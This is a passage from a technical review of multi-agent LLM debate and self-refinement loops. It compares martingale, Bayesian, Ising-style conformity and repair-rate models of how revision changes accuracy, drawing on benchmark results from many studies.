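The martingale theorem concerns the agents' average accuracy before the vote, so accuracy after a vote can't test it directly. Choi and colleagues plotted this average over five rounds and found nearly flat lines on most benchmarks. But their plot starts after the first revision. With Qwen, a single agent got 81.4% on arithmetic, while the debating agents averaged 54.0% after round 1 and 48.8% after round 2. On word problems, the corresponding figures were 87.1%, 77.4% and 72.7%. On formal logic, the average fell from 49.4% after round 1 to 40.5% after round 5. On medical and common-sense questions, the average was one or two points higher than a single agent's accuracy.

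Drops as large as those in arithmetic are hard to reconcile with a neutral process. They suggest that reading other solutions made these agents worse at mathematics, which the theory doesn't explain. The theory fits the later rounds better than the first, when most of the change happened.

A more direct check supported the theory. Choi and colleagues stopped sparse debates on formal logic, ran the next round five times from the same point, and compared the average accuracy with the accuracy before that round. Across three rounds and two models, the difference was never more than 2.3 percentage points. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* also supports the theory, reporting that a peer's reasoning corrected agents' answers nearly as often as it made them wrong.

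Accuracy can also stay flat because agents don't change their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three newer models, including the GPT-5.6 family and Qwen3.8-27B, discuss 50 opinion questions. The agents' last choice matched their first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, although they often voiced disagreement when told to be hostile. In the counting model, an agent torn 60 to 40 between two answers would change its answer from one round to the next about half the time by chance. The model can match Qian's results only if the agents start out almost certain. Qian could read the probabilities in the open models, and the probability of the chosen option did stay close to 1. Since the questions had no right answers, the study can't show whether such agents would change their answers in response to a good argument.

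### Tilting the odds towards the right answer

If neutrality depends on treating right and wrong answers alike, a loop can avoid it by giving right answers more influence. Choi and colleagues measured the potential gain by freezing an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, which nobody could do in practice. Five rounds of decentralized debate with Qwen then reached an average accuracy of 82.9%, six points above the vote. They also tried practical substitutes, in which agents kept an answer that matched the previous majority, or adopted that majority 30% of the time. These raised accuracy from 70.8% without intervention to 75.2% and 75.8%, still below the vote's 76.9%.

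Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach a different theorem by changing what agents learn from an answer. In their model, agents treat each response as a clue to the correct interpretation of the question, which they call a latent concept. Write h for a possible interpretation, x for the question and z₁, …, zₙ for the responses. An agent updates by Bayes' rule:

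P(h | x, z₁, …, zₙ) ∝ P(h) × P(x | h) × P(z₁ | h) × … × P(zₙ | h).

The clues multiply, whereas in Choi and colleagues' model they add. Suppose an agent considers two interpretations equally likely beforehand, the question favours the right one by 1.5 to 1, and each response favours the interpretation it points to by 3 to 1. If three of five responses point to the right interpretation, the odds become 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 to 1, or 82%. Adding counts would have left the agents in the flight example at 60%.

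Hu and colleagues prove that under these conditions debate is more accurate than the vote on the first answers. The proof assumes that the right interpretation fits the question best and makes a correct answer most likely, that no agent rules it out, that at least one first response points clearly to it, and that responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed. The last assumption is the most doubtful after the first round, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying or a strong shared bias would violate it. One good first response also doesn't guarantee a correct final answer. With the numbers above, the right interpretation has a probability of only 5% after one right response and four wrong ones. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026), which also treats debate as Bayesian updating, similarly concludes that an agent can move towards a wrong answer even when its peers' solutions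 contain useful information.

Hu and colleagues' own results were mixed. Groups of seven agents debated for up to ten rounds on six benchmarks, most of which asked them to judge other models' answers. Debate beat the vote in 15 of 22 comparisons, lost in six and tied in one. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model, debate won on all six benchmarks by 0.8 to 4.1 points. With Llama-3.1-8B, debate lost by 7.8 points on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench. Most of the differences were about the size of the standard errors or smaller, though the consistent wins with Gemini suggest that debate may help that model. On JudgeBench, the agents in most groups were either all correct or all wrong by round 2, as we would expect under the chance view when agents copy one another.

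Weighting answers by confidence is another way to give right answers more influence. It drops the assumption that every answer counts the same. Suppose that, of the five agents with three counts out of five for 12:00, three answer correctly with a confidence of 0.8 and two answer wrongly with 0.5. The right count becomes 3 + 2.4 = 5.4 out of a total of 8.4, so each agent's chance of answering correctly rises from 60% to 64%. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that such weighting raises the expected chance of a right answer whenever more confident answers are more often right.

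Language models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to state confidence that matched their accuracy and to use the confidence other agents stated. Debate among the trained models beat a vote among the untrained ones in 15 of 16 comparisons, by up to 6.2 points. Some of that gain could come from the training itself, so a better control is a version they trained to combine answers without rewarding accurate confidence. When both versions started from varied answers, the one trained on confidence scored higher in 15 of 16 comparisons, usually by less than three points.

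Liu and colleagues drop the assumption that agents only count. In their model, an agent also adds counts based on its own critique of what it has read. Let δ be the extra weight that this critique gives to the right answer, beyond what the agent's current chance would predict. The expected change in one round is then

E[p′] − p = δ / (C + M),

where M is the number of counts that the agent adds in that round. With δ = 0, this is the martingale again. With a positive δ, accuracy rises, but C grows every round, so the same quality of critique adds less and less. The total gain grows only like the logarithm of the number of rounds, while the agents' answers become more alike and the vote loses force. This would explain why many debates improve for a round or two and then decline.

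Liu and colleagues tried to raise δ by training each model on its own conflicting answers. The model solved a mathematics problem several times, read one solution with its most common answer and one with its second most common, and earned a reward if its next answer was correct. They trained the comparison model with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same kind of problems. They ran the test with five agents and one round of debate on four sets of competition-style mathematics problems.

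| Model | Training | Vote (%) | Debate (%) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 32.8 | 33.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | With debate | 34.1 | 35.8 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 52.8 | 52.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | With debate | 54.2 | 57.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 54.2 | 53.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | With debate | 56.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 |

This is the best evidence that discussion itself can improve accuracy, because the vote and the debate use the same trained model. It also supports the chance view for models without debate training, because one round of discussion changed their average by less than a point. But taking more votes remains a strong alternative. The debate-trained Qwen3-8B averaged 65.0% when it voted over 32 answers per problem (four on the easiest set), compared with 61.6% for the debate, which uses ten answers but longer prompts.

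### Choosing what to debate, and when

Choosing varied first answers can also improve a loop's chance of success before the discussion starts. Zhu and colleagues generated ten first answers instead of five and kept the five that differed most, so the assumption that the debate starts from a random sample no longer holds. The share of questions on which at least one of the five was right rose from 79% to 91% with Qwen and from 74% to 90% with Llama. Without any training, debate from these answers beat the vote in 11 of 16 comparisons, though it had twice as many first answers to choose from.

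Selecting for variety hurts when the right answer is already popular. If eight of ten answers are right and the other two are different mistakes, the varied selection keeps both mistakes and only three of the right answers, so the correct share falls from 80% to 60%. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof by assuming that more distinct answers never make success less likely. Their data only weakly support this. The correlation between initial variety and the gain from debate was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama, though debate tended to help more on harder benchmarks, where first answers vary more anyway.

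Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that the two theorems are compatible because one describes discussions among equals and the other describes discussions in which a participant has useful information to add. Their system is designed to hold only the second kind. A lead agent first answers alone, and if the model gave high probability to every word of the answer, the system stops there. Otherwise the leader consults one other agent at a time, starting with one that challenges its answer. This design drops both the equal roles and the assumption that every question gets a debate.

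Yoa and colleagues' system uses much less computation than a vote among seven agents but is only slightly more accurate. On 500 mathematics problems with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system scored 87.2% with about 1,100 tokens per problem. The seven-agent vote scored 86.4% with 5,200, and an ordinary debate among three agents scored 74.8% with 11,800. A vote among five copies of the system scored 88.0% with about the same computation as the seven-agent vote. That comparison is fairer than most because it holds computation roughly constant, but the difference of 1.6 points amounts to eight problems.

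It takes less work to apply the same idea by leaving the debate as it is and questioning only its final vote. *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026) studied debates among three different models on six benchmarks and found that the minority was right in roughly one in four cases where the agents disagreed. A small classifier, trained on features of the debate logs, decided when to overturn the majority. It was right in 81.2% of the cases where it overturned the majority, and accuracy rose on all six benchmarks. A language model acting as judge chose more of the correct minority answers but overturned so many correct majorities that overall accuracy fell.

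## The third view: a shared bias and conformity decide the outcome

If every agent gives an answer a 52% chance, averaging keeps it at 52%, and so does the counting model, on average. Under the shared-bias view, the same group can become nearly unanimous if the agents share a slight bias, because they run on the same model, and also conform, meaning that a majority attracts each agent out of proportion to its size. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, uses a physics model of magnets to work out when this happens.

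### From magnets to agents

In the physicists' Ising model, each atom in a metal is a tiny magnet that points up or down. It tends to line up with its neighbours and with any outside magnetic field, while heat makes it flip at random. The metal is magnetic only below a critical temperature, because above it the random flips keep the atoms from lining up. Economists have used similar mathematics for people choosing between two options. Brock and Durlauf (1995), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, showed that more than one outcome becomes possible once social influence passes a threshold.

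Okawa replaces the atoms with agents. Count each answer for the option that the agents lean towards as +1 and each answer for the other as −1, and let m(t) be the group's average after round t. An even split gives m = 0, a unanimous group gives 1 or −1, and the share choosing the favoured option is (1 + m)/2. The rule is

m(t + 1) = tanh[b(J m(t) + h)].

J is the strength of conformity, and h is the agents' own leaning. The factor b equals 1/T, where T is now the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its words. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between −1 and 1.

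The curve comes from how an agent chooses. The total pull on an agent is u = b(J m + h), and the agent picks the favoured option with probability eᵘ/(eᵘ + e⁻ᵘ), which is 50% when u is 0 and 88% when u is 1. Subtracting the probability of the other option gives tanh(u), the expected average of the next round's answers. In the fuller version for debates, J is the conformity per peer times the number of peers an agent reads, and h is the sum of a pull towards the correct answer and a bias.

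### Why behaviour changes at bJ = 1

If the agents have no leaning, a slight majority m becomes about bJ × m in the next round, because tanh(u) is almost equal to u when u is small. When bJ = 0.8, the majority shrinks by a fifth each round, and the group drifts back to an even split. When bJ = 1.5, it grows by half each round until the curve flattens and the growth stops.

Now add a small leaning, bh = 0.04. Agents that answer alone then choose the favoured option 52% of the time.

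| Share choosing the favoured option (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 7 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bJ = 0.8 | 52.0 | 53.6 | 54.9 | 55.9 | 57.3 | 58.1 | 59.4 |
| bJ = 1.5 | 52.0 | 55.0 | 59.4 | 65.5 | 81.4 | 91.2 | 93.7 |
| bJ = 1.5, lower start | 40.0 | 37.3 | 33.6 | 28.8 | 17.9 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Below the threshold, conformity multiplies a small leaning by roughly 1/(1 − bJ), which is five when bJ is 0.8. Above it, the outcome also depends on where the group starts. With bJ = 1.5, the equation m = tanh(1.5m + 0.04) has three solutions, with 93.7%, 46.0% and 8.0% of agents on the option they would slightly favour alone. The middle solution is a tipping point. A group that starts above 46% rises to 94%, while one that starts below it falls to 8%, leaving 92% of its agents on the option they would slightly disfavour alone.

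The second outcome needs a bJ somewhat above 1, because conformity has to overcome the leaning. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, derive the boundary. In Okawa's symbols, the second outcome exists when

bh < √(bJ(bJ − 1)) − artanh √(1 − 1/(bJ)),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For bh = 0.04, this means a bJ above about 1.16.

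De Marzo and colleagues also provide the best evidence that both outcomes occur. They ran groups of 50 identical agents in which one randomly picked agent at a time saw everyone else's opinion and chose its own again. When Gemma 3 27B agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups that started evenly split always moved to the first. Groups that started with 90% on the second almost always stayed there, and those that started with 70% went either way. Every group choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels ended up on renewable energy. Across nine models, the boundary correctly sorted most opinion pairs into those where a group could get stuck on the disfavoured side and those where it recovered.

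### Portfolios and judges

Okawa looked for the same effect in two more realistic tasks. In the first, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents each proposed a diversified portfolio for $10,000, read the others' proposals and revised their own. Okawa measured bias as the share of the money in US companies. In the second, six copies of GPT-3.5, or six of GPT-4, judged whether GPT-3.5's or GPT-4's answer to a question was better. The answers came from 148 cases in MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions. Here the bias was a preference for answers by the judges' own model. The loops ran for seven rounds at temperatures from 0 to 1.5.

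At a temperature of 0.1, the agents reached a biased consensus within one or two rounds in both tasks. The portfolios became heavily American, and the GPT-3.5 judges strongly preferred GPT-3.5's answers. At 0.8 and above, the groups amplified their initial leanings less. Below about 0.5, portfolio returns were also lower and the judges agreed less with human ratings. The model can reproduce the fast consensus at low temperature. If the temperature in the example with bJ = 1.5 falls to a fifth of its value, bJ becomes 7.5 and bh becomes 0.2, and the group goes from 60% to 97% in a single round.

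The judging task is the more convincing of the two because human ratings show when a preference is mistaken. Okawa measured investment returns over only five weeks, from December 2025 to January 2026, and acknowledges that short-term market movements could affect them.

### Controlled tests

To set the leaning directly, Okawa gave the agents choices without a right answer. They picked the letter O or the letter I, or decided whether Jane or John should take on a task such as coordinating a security detail. Okawa then raised the score that the language model assigns to one option before picking, which changes h, and varied the temperature. With GPT-4.1 Nano, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3, a large increase in the score produced near-unanimity, while a small increase did so only at low temperatures. Agreement also weakened when each agent read fewer other agents, as the mathematical model predicts.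 In groups of eleven at a temperature of 1.2, the fitted formula usually matched the final result within the margin of error.

These tests give clearer evidence of strong consensus than of shared bias. Okawa's maps of the results plot the absolute value of m, which is large whichever option the agents agree on. Above the threshold, the model predicts agreement even when h is zero, and in that case which option they agree on is random.

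The fits also gave the GPT models a negative J on the Jane-or-John task, so those agents tended to move away from the majority. Any consensus among them must come from a strong shared bias. Lowering the temperature makes copies of a model answer more alike, even if they never read one another's answers. With J = 0, cutting the temperature to a tenth of its value raises bh from 0.04 to 0.4 and the favoured share from 52% to 69%.

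De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to measure shared bias and conformity separately. Agents on a grid saw whether each of their four neighbours had said yes or no, then chose one of the two words themselves, with no question to discuss. In all three models, which had 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, agreement at low temperatures came mostly from a shared preference for one word. For Llama 3.1 8B, the most responsive model, the fitted strength of this preference was 2.8, while the influence of one neighbour was 0.35. Four neighbours who agree therefore have a combined influence of 1.4, half the strength of the preference. Conformity affected that model's choices less than bias did, but a prompt with nothing to discuss gives agents little reason to follow one another.

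### Small groups blur the threshold

The change at bJ = 1 is sharp only in an infinitely large group. In a group of N agents, chance shifts m by on the order of 1/√N in each round. Suppose again that bJ is 1.5 and each agent starts with a 52% chance of choosing the favoured option. In a group of a thousand, the first answers almost never fall below the tipping point of 46%. In a group of eleven, they fall below it about 45% of the time, and later rounds can move the group back across it. Okawa's small groups therefore changed gradually from weak to strong consensus as the temperature fell.

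*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) proves that the threshold stays at 1 for any group size as long as agents respond to a majority in the same way. But a small group can reach full agreement by chance even on the disordered side of the threshold. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) reports that agents trying to settle on a shared name still reached full consensus at a temperature of 2.0, where one of the models was nominally in the disordered range. For debates among three to ten agents, the theory can indicate which changes make a biased consensus more likely, but it can't identify a safe setting.

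### Mixing different agents

If the agents differ, the group's next average is the mean of several tanh curves, each with its own J and h. Opposite leanings partly cancel, and the mean curve is less steep than that of the most conformist agents. Okawa tested this with groups of three at a temperature of 1.2. As the push towards one option varied, groups of a single model (GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek) ended with m between −0.7 and 0.5, while groups with one agent from each model stayed between −0.5 and 0.2. Okawa had closely predicted the mixed groups' results from fits to the single-model groups alone, which makes this one of the stronger tests of the theory.

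The evidence for mixing temperatures is weaker. In the portfolio task, Okawa compared agents at temperatures of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 with agents that all ran at 1.5. The bias measure fell from 0.918 to 0.898, a drop of about twice the standard error of each figure. The return rose from 1.52 to 1.61, a rise of less than one standard error. The theory predicts almost no effect, because the average of 1/T is 0.669 for the mixed group and 0.667 for the uniform one, which makes their curves almost identical. A similar mix of judges produced a gain smaller than the margin of error.

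### Temperature and group size in practice

In Okawa's formula, b is exactly 1/T, so raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 should weaken both conformity and leaning fivefold. De Marzo and colleagues tested that range with Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, and the fitted values barely changed. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, had likewise seen no substantial change between 0.2 and 1.0. Random variation in the prompts may explain this. In the 2026 experiments the order of the listed opinions changed from prompt to prompt, and in the 2024 ones the names of the two opinions were swapped at random. An agent that responds almost predictably to each prompt would still look random across many prompts, whatever its temperature. De Nobili found that raising the temperature did weaken both forces, but at different rates in different models. It is safer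 to read b as standing for all the randomness in an agent's choices, with temperature as only one source.

The formula also makes J proportional to the number of peers an agent reads, so going from 20 agents to 500 would multiply J by about 26. But in the 2026 experiments J stayed level or rose slightly over that range, and in the 2024 paper it usually fell as groups grew. Agents seem to respond to the majority's share of the group, so a larger group doesn't automatically conform more.

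### Useful agreement

Conformity amplifies a leaning towards the right answer just as it amplifies a bias. If the favoured option in the example is correct, the group with bJ = 1.5 ends up 94% right. Doubling the temperature cuts bJ to 0.75 and bh to 0.02, and the group settles at 54%. The same change would prevent near-unanimous error in a group with the opposite leaning, so whether more randomness helps depends on which way the agents lean.

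Agents may also respond more strongly to right answers than to wrong ones, which Okawa's single J can't represent. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) fitted a more flexible version of the magnet model to thousands of groups, mostly of 32 agents, that exchanged short messages for eight rounds. They used GPT-4o mini and three smaller open models. On both mathematics problems and political statements, all four models were on the ordered side of the critical point, where groups tend to form firm opinions. A version of the rule also predicted the next answers of agents in a group of 64, half GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with about 80% accuracy on a measure where repeating the last answer scores 50%.

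On the mathematics problems, more groups with every model went from a wrong majority to a right one than the reverse. In the fits, a peer marked as friendly pulled 11% to 17% harder when its answer was right. Correct answers may have come with better arguments. But in the formula, a fixed amount of extra pull from each right peer has the same effect on an agent as an extra leaning towards the right answer that grows with the number of peers. The fit alone therefore can't show whether the messages persuaded the agents or the agents already leaned towards the right answer more than El and colleagues had estimated.

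## The fourth view: loops improve answers when revision fixes more than it breaks

The effect of revision on accuracy depends on how many wrong answers each round fixes and how many right ones it breaks. The repair view starts from these counts and leaves open why agents change their answers. It is easiest to explain for self-refinement, in which one model revises its own answer.

### Two rates and a limit

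From here on, let c be the chance that a right answer stays right through one round, and r the chance that the round fixes a wrong one. If a(t) is the accuracy after round t, then

a(t + 1) = c a(t) + r (1 − a(t)).

The first term counts the right answers that survive, and the second counts the wrong ones that revision fixes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive where this leads. Accuracy stops changing at the value a* for which a* = c a* + r (1 − a*), so

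a* = r / (1 − c + r).

Subtracting a* from both sides of the rule gives a(t + 1) − a* = (c − r)(a(t) − a*). The distance to the limit therefore shrinks by the factor c − r every round, and the starting accuracy does not affect the limit.

| Accuracy (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.95, r = 0.10 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 76.3 | 74.9 | 72.6 | 69.3 | 66.7 |
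| c = 0.99, r = 0.10 | 80.0 | 81.2 | 82.3 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 87.5 | 90.9 |

The model in the first row gets worse even though it fixes wrong answers at twice the rate at which it breaks right ones. At 80% accuracy, a hundred answers include 80 right and 20 wrong, so it breaks four and fixes two. The same model would improve if it started at 50%. In the second row, the model breaks one right answer in a hundred instead of one in twenty, and the limit rises from 67% to 91%. To reach that limit while still breaking one right answer in twenty, it would have to fix half of its wrong answers in every round.

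*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) turns this into a break-even rule. A round helps only if r is greater than (1 − c) × a/(1 − a), where a is the accuracy before the round. The multiplier a/(1 − a) is 3 when a is 75% and 19 when a is 95%. A model that starts at 95% and breaks more than one in nineteen of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one. A loop that helps on a hard benchmark can therefore lower accuracy on an easy one.

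The same accounting works when answers are chosen by vote. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) refines several attempts at each question in parallel. It then takes the number of questions on which the most common answer changes from wrong to right and subtracts the number on which it changes from right to wrong.

### How well the formula fits

Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight benchmarks and eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, though not on every combination. They asked each question again, measured c and r from that single round, and used those values to predict the next rounds. The predicted curves lie close to the measured ones over five rounds, but they report no figure for the error.

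In a harder test, the researchers gave Llama3-8B right or wrong first answers so that its starting accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%, and it converged to about the same accuracy each time. They also reproduced a failure. When they prompted Llama3-8B with "Are you sure?", its accuracy on grade-school word problems fell round by round towards a limit below its starting point. They attribute this to the prompt making the model less confident in its right answers, which lowers c.

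The formula assumes that c and r stay the same from round to round. Yang and colleagues found that they were nearly constant for Llama3-8B, and *MarkovScale* (2026), which uses the same two-state model, also reports rates stable enough for prediction. But the rates may change when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model can never solve half of the questions. On the other half, it starts at 50% accuracy, fixes wrong answers half of the time and never breaks a right one. The first round fixes one in six of all the wrong answers, so the formula predicts that overall accuracy will climb to 100%. It actually levels off at 50%, because a growing share of the remaining wrong answers are to questions the model can't solve.

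Reitich measured how much this matters on generated arithmetic problems of five depths. When the mix of problems stayed the same, rates pooled over all depths predicted accuracy to within 0.8 percentage points on average. When all the problems had the same depth, the pooled rates were off by an average of 7.1 points, and separate rates for each depth were off by 3.8. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports a different kind of drift. Over successive rounds, models flagged more of their wrong answers but recognized fewer of their right ones, and ended up changing right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy in such a loop can end below the limit calculated from its first round.

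### From the failures of 2023 to later models

The best-known evidence against self-refinement comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer without any outside feedback, and then answered again with the review in its context.

| Accuracy (%) | Word problems: first answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Common sense: first answer | Round 1 | Round 2 |
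|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Every model got worse on both benchmarks. Earlier papers had reported gains, and Huang and colleagues traced these to flaws in the tests. Some loops had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, which makes c equal to 1. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% on the word problems and 89.7% on common sense. But the common-sense questions are multiple-choice, so a model that learns each time that it was wrong can reach that score by guessing. In another case, where the task was to write text using a list of given concepts, the feedback prompt had explained the task better than the first prompt did. With a fuller first prompt, the model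 scored 81.8% before any revision, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

Huang and colleagues also repeated Du and colleagues' debate on all 1,319 word problems in the benchmark instead of a hundred. Three GPT-3.5 agents scored 83.0% after two rounds, which took nine responses per problem. A vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

These totals don't reveal the two rates. GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 in its first round on the word problems. Reitich points out that it must have broken between 8 and 17 answers, but could have fixed anywhere from none to all 9 of its wrong ones.

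In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models revise their answers once, without feedback. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, for 10 of 28 on grade-school word problems, and for 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation. So most models now gain on the two reasoning tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, gained 11.2 percentage points on the causal questions because it fixed 40% of its wrong answers and broke only 3% of its right ones.

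Some of the gains may have little to do with finding mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on the word problems, but 17.4% is far below what this model normally scores on them, so a second attempt may mostly have fixed answers that were incomplete or unreadable to the scoring program. Zhang checked the records of two other models in detail. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which started at 92.5%, fixed 27 answers and broke 31, and about half of its first attempts had hit the limit on reasoning tokens. OLMo-3-7B kept every answer that the program could read, so its accuracy stayed at 40.4%. A value of c near 1 therefore doesn't prove that a model can recognize a right answer.

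The wording of the revision request also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same first answers to the yes-or-no questions. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it the least, and pushing the models to switch answers broke more answers than it fixed.

Stronger models also have less to gain from the start, because their break-even multiplier is higher, and their remaining errors may be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors by the third round, while a stronger DeepSeek model stopped at 20% after the first. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's other errors were more often in how it set up the problem or reasoned about it. A model can often catch a calculation slip by rechecking the numbers, but to fix a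 wrong set-up it has to find a different approach.

### Reading another agent's answer

A group may repair errors better than a model working alone. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) describes models that reliably fix an error when the prompt attributes it to someone else, but miss the same error in their own output. In a debate, nearly all the text an agent reads comes from others, which should raise r even when every agent runs on the same model. The blind spot isn't total, though. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of several open-weight models, and the models often corrected them as they continued. A planted error may be easier to notice than one the model would have made on its own.

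Reading others' answers can also lower c, depending on which model reads which. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 and Mistral the same 500 arithmetic problems, first alone and then with the other's worked solution. After reading Llama's solutions, Mistral fixed 263 answers and broke 10, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. After reading Mistral's solutions, Llama fixed 32 and broke 114, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%.

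### Many chains and one vote

A loop can also succeed when each of its chains of revisions is usually wrong. If r is 0.02 and c is 0.94, each chain's chance of being right approaches 25%. If the other 75% of the answers are scattered over many different mistakes, the right answer is still the most common and wins the vote.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) applied this to an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*. From 60 AIME problems set in 2024 and 2025, they picked the nine that the model had failed even with a vote over 128 attempts. They ran 64 separate chains of 80 rounds on each problem. In every round, the model wrote a short report on its current solution and then a new solution, regardless of what the report concluded. The final vote covered the last ten answers from each chain, 640 per problem.

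The vote was right on five of the nine problems. On those five, the share of right answers was 80%, 65%, 40%, 25% and 20%, so two votes were right even though at least three quarters of the answers were wrong. On the problem where 25% of the answers were right, none of the 128 independent attempts had been right. Over the full benchmark, the average accuracy of a single chain rose from 82.8% to 89.3% on the 2024 problems and from 74.4% to 83.4% on the 2025 problems.

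This took about 10,300 model calls per problem, far more than the 128 in the comparison vote. More votes would probably not have closed the gap, since a larger vote only makes the most common first answer more certain to win. The method has the opposite weakness to self-refinement. It can work with a low r and a mediocre c, but it fails if the wrong answers agree with one another, as the shared-bias view predicts for copies of one model.

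The scoring covers only final answers, and a right answer can follow from bad reasoning. In one published example, the task is to find the smallest possible sum of distances from a point to the corners of a pentagon. In its revised solution, the model reaches the right value, writes that the pentagon's shape makes this value impossible, and still gives it as the final answer.

### Parallel-Distill-Refine

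Parallel-Distill-Refine also shares information between drafts by starting each new round from a summary of the last round's drafts. A typical run produced 16 drafts, then 8, then 4, then a final one. Each call reads only one summary, so prompts stay short however many rounds there are. The summary can also be a selection of whole drafts, and its contents strongly affect the result.

Madaan and colleagues count tokens in two ways. The sequential budget covers only the calls on the path to the final answer, and stands for waiting time. The total budget covers every draft, and stands for cost. With o3-mini and about 49,000 sequential tokens for each method, the scores were as follows:

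| Accuracy (%) | One long chain of reasoning | Self-refinement | Parallel-Distill-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.9 | 81.5 | 86.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 73.5 | 77.1 | 82.9 |

Self-refinement helped here, unlike in 2023. o3-mini improved more when it had to list the flaws in its solution before rewriting it. In a separate comparison, this step raised its AIME 2025 score from 73.1% to 77.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained almost nothing from it.

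Parallel drafts can lose their accuracy advantage when both methods use the same total number of tokens. Self-refinement with Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 90.4% on AIME 2024 after 17 rounds and 442,000 tokens. Parallel-Distill-Refine reached 90.6% with the same total, but only 172,000 of its tokens were sequential, so for that model the parallel drafts mainly saved time. With o3-mini, Parallel-Distill-Refine scored higher whether the methods were matched on sequential tokens or on total tokens. Madaan and colleagues did not compare it with a majority vote over the same number of drafts, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from taking many samples.

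They looked closely at four AIME 2024 problems that Gemini usually failed, using a longer loop whose first round had 32 drafts instead of 16. On one problem, 3 of the 32 drafts were correct, and the loop's success rate rose from 7 runs in 16 to 10. On another, 3 of the 32 were also correct, but the rate stayed at 3 in 16. On the last two problems, no draft was correct, and extra computation didn't help. A correct draft in the first round seems to have been necessary for improvement on these problems, but it wasn't enough. The correct draft also had to be included in the summary, and the model had to choose it over 29 wrong ones.

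### Recursive Self-Aggregation

Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, do without a shared summary. Their loop works as follows:

1. The model writes N solutions independently.
2. For each of N new solutions, the program draws K of the old ones at random.
3. The model reads the question and those K solutions, and writes an improved solution.
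4. The N new solutions replace the old ones, and the loop returns to step 2 until it has run T steps.
5. The program picks one of the last N solutions at random as the answer.

With K = 1, the loop refines each solution on its own. With N = 16, K = 4 and T = 10, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 37.8% to 59.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. That beat Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's slower reasoning system, at about a tenth of the cost.

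The comparison with other methods used a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with the same settings. The vote used 160 answers per question, to match the loop's 16 solutions over ten steps. Self-refinement revised a single solution ten times.

| Accuracy (%) | One answer | Self-refinement | Vote over 160 | Recursive Self-Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 43.9 | 53.3 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
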